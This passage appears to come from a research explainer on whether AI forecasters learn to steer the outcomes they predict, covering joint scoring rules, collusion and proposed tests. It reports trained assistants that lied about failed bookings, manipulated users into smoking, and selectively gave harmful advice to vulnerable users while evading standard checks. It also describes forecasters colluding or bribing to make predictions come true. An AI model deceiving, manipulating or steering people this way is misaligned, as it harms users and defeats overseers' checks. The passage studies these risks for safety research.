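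The plans also have to be specific. "Sell the bond" leaves the pace open, so a forecast could still influence how fast the funds sell. More detail means more plans to compare, but the client needs only ten comparisons for 1,024 plans if it repeatedly splits the list in half and asks which half leads to the better result.

The method is less effective for forecasts that don't name a plan. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's longer account of the work, considers a case in which the public sees only one forecaster's forecast and the others stay sealed until the outcome is known. The forecasters then settle on a self-consistent forecast if there is one, but if there are several, they have no incentive to favor one over another. In the bank run example, they could settle on 10%, 60% or 90%.

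### What Hudson's trained models did

Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight plans. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated client usually chose the plans with the best forecasts. The training gradient included each forecast's effect on the client's choice, so the networks could learn to steer that choice.

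Networks trained alone learned to steer. They became the most accurate networks on the plans the client adopted, but their accuracy across all eight plans rose at first and then fell sharply. The client's results stopped improving at about the same point. The problem was self-reinforcing, because the worse a network's forecast for a plan was, the more it gained by keeping the client away from that plan. An advisor's builders could easily miss this problem if they checked only the forecasts for plans that clients carried out.

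With joint scoring, accuracy improved both on adopted plans and across all plans, and the client's results kept improving. Hudson also tried to retrain networks that already steered so that they would stop. Removing the client's choice from the gradient reduced steering, but joint scoring between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced it faster and further.

These experiments show that a model trained by gradient descent will learn to steer outcomes if the training program calculates the effect of steering for it, but they don't show how often an ordinarily trained language model would learn to do this.

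### When competition stops working

Hudson's proof assumes the forecasters all know the same things. Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing and always reports 50%, so its Brier loss is always 0.25. If the client averages the two forecasts, an honest first forecaster gets plan A adopted and scores 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. By reporting 5% for A, it gets B adopted and scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The first forecaster again has an incentive to steer, because the second forecaster's loss no longer changes with the difficulty of the question.

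One way to give forecasters the same knowledge is to use copies of one model, but each copy must then treat the other's forecast as fixed. A copy that assumes the other will always match its report expects a score of zero whatever it reports, so it has no reason to be honest. In the experiments, the training program held the other copy's forecast constant, but *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* says that getting capable models to reason as if it were fixed is an open problem.

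The proof also assumes that forecasters don't collude. Their scores always add to zero, so their total stays the same even if they all lie. In the table above, two forecasters that both lie about A each get zero, the same as if both were honest. If they had some other reason to want B adopted, they could agree to lie, provided each trusted the other not to break the agreement to gain 0.30 points.

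Cooperation between some forecasters can help the client, though. Suppose A has a 60% chance of success and B has 55%, and the client averages three forecasts. If all three forecasters report 0% for A and 55% for B, no single forecaster can get A adopted. Even if one switches to 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages are about 33% and 37%, so the client still adopts B. Two forecasters acting together could get A adopted and profit from the third one's error. The longer version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging works with any number of forecasters if groups can cooperate in this way.

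Joint scoring also offers no protection if the forecasters can do more than forecast. A reader gave Hudson the example of a forecaster that predicts the favourite in an election will lose to a rival, then bribes the favourite to drop out. Hudson agreed that forecasters able to act in the world would have this incentive. An advisor that can also trade the bond whose price it forecasts would have the same incentive.

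### Language models trained to please users

For language models, the best evidence that training can teach them to influence people comes from assistants. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down, and the training then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely.

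In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users reacted badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant mostly stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

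In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gave more positive feedback if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.

When only 2% of users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users and give harmful advice to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

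Talking users out of a booking resembles an advisor steering clients away from a plan that would score badly, and getting users to smoke resembles an advisor steering an outcome. The model learned both strategies within a few rounds, from random variation in its own replies.

But the reward was users' approval, which came within one or two exchanges and was easy to increase through flattery. A forecaster's score may arrive months later, and its forecast may be only one of many influences on the outcome. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than in short conversations. All the users were also simulated. The study is therefore strong evidence against training an advisor on clients' ratings, but only weak evidence that an advisor trained for accuracy would learn to steer outcomes.

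### No direct test of language-model forecasters

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model to forecast events, lets its forecasts affect those events, and measures whether it learns to steer them.

In the closest experiments, models predict their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained GPT-4o on records of how the model had answered questions. The model's accuracy at predicting features of its own answers rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on types of question it had not trained on.

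*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) repeated this kind of training with four other models and found that learning to predict their behaviour also changed it, so a model could end up describing how it used to act. The prediction and the event affect each other here, as they do for an advisor. But the models learned from fixed records of past behaviour, so they were not rewarded for becoming more predictable. Researchers could test for steering by rewarding a model for correct self-predictions over many rounds and checking whether its behaviour becomes more uniform.

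### Whether training on the past is enough

Suppose builders train an advisor only on events that its forecasts could not have affected, and then people start to act on its advice. A system that reports its actual probability estimate would do as well in training as one that gives whichever report has the best expected score. The two reports are identical when forecasts have no influence, so no amount of such data can distinguish the systems, and they differ only once people act on the forecasts.

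Bengio and colleagues argue that training would not favor the score-seeking system, because it never rewarded influence. If a goal-seeking process arose inside the network anyway, they would rely on their safety theorem's assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare. Their Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long-running schemes harder to carry out. They acknowledge that such a hidden process could still give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

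Hudson doubts that training a model on data its predictions can't affect will give it the right incentives when its predictions can affect outcomes. A capable model could work out that some forecasts come true because people hear them, even if its training data contained no examples of this. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* adds that any process that selects for good predictors also selects for goal-seeking systems that imitate them.

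Knowing how to steer outcomes doesn't give a forecaster a reason to do it, just as being able to throw a match doesn't give a footballer a reason to. The underlying disagreement between the two sides is whether training on past events produces systems that choose the answers they expect to score best.

The experiments with small networks give each side some support. Removing the client's choice from the gradient, which Hudson compares to training on historical data, weakened steering in networks that had already learned it. But training the networks on historical data first made no major difference to Hudson's results, so it apparently gave little protection against steering once later training rewarded it.

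A model trained on the past might also not treat its task as forecasting the future. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's models whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Their best guess was that models of that time mostly predicted text from an alternative present rather than from the future. Such a model would be unlikely to steer outcomes, but equally unlikely to warn people about the effects of its advice. They suggested training models on documents in order of date, so that predicting each new document requires predicting the future.

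To test which of the two positions is right, researchers could train language models only on past events, then ask them for forecasts that simulated readers will see and react to. They could use the earlier examples of the company and the accident, because a higher forecast makes the company more likely to fail and the accident less likely to happen. Suppose that if nobody hears a forecast, the company has a 60% chance of failing and the accident has an 80% chance of happening.

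| How the model forecasts | Company's failure | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 60% | 80% |
| Gives an honest forecast that allows for its influence | 70% | 70% |
| Chooses the forecast with the best expected score | 80% | 67% |

The experiment needs both cases because a model that was merely overconfident would go above 70% in each. The instructions shouldn't mention scores, or the model might steer because it thought the researchers had asked it to. The three-point gap in the accident case would take many questions to detect, unless the readers reacted more strongly.

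If models trained on the past kept giving the forecasts in the first two rows as they became more capable and had more time to reason, that would support Bengio and colleagues. If their forecasts moved towards those in the third row, Hudson's doubt would be justified. A comparison group of models trained on the results of their own published forecasts would show whether the test could detect steering.

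Hudson suggests that a model's training include practice cases where its forecasts can influence simple AI decision makers. The model might learn to avoid steering in cases like those but not in others, although Hudson thinks that would be a somewhat unnatural lesson. Researchers could check for this by training the model on cases about companies and accidents, for example, and testing it on bank runs.
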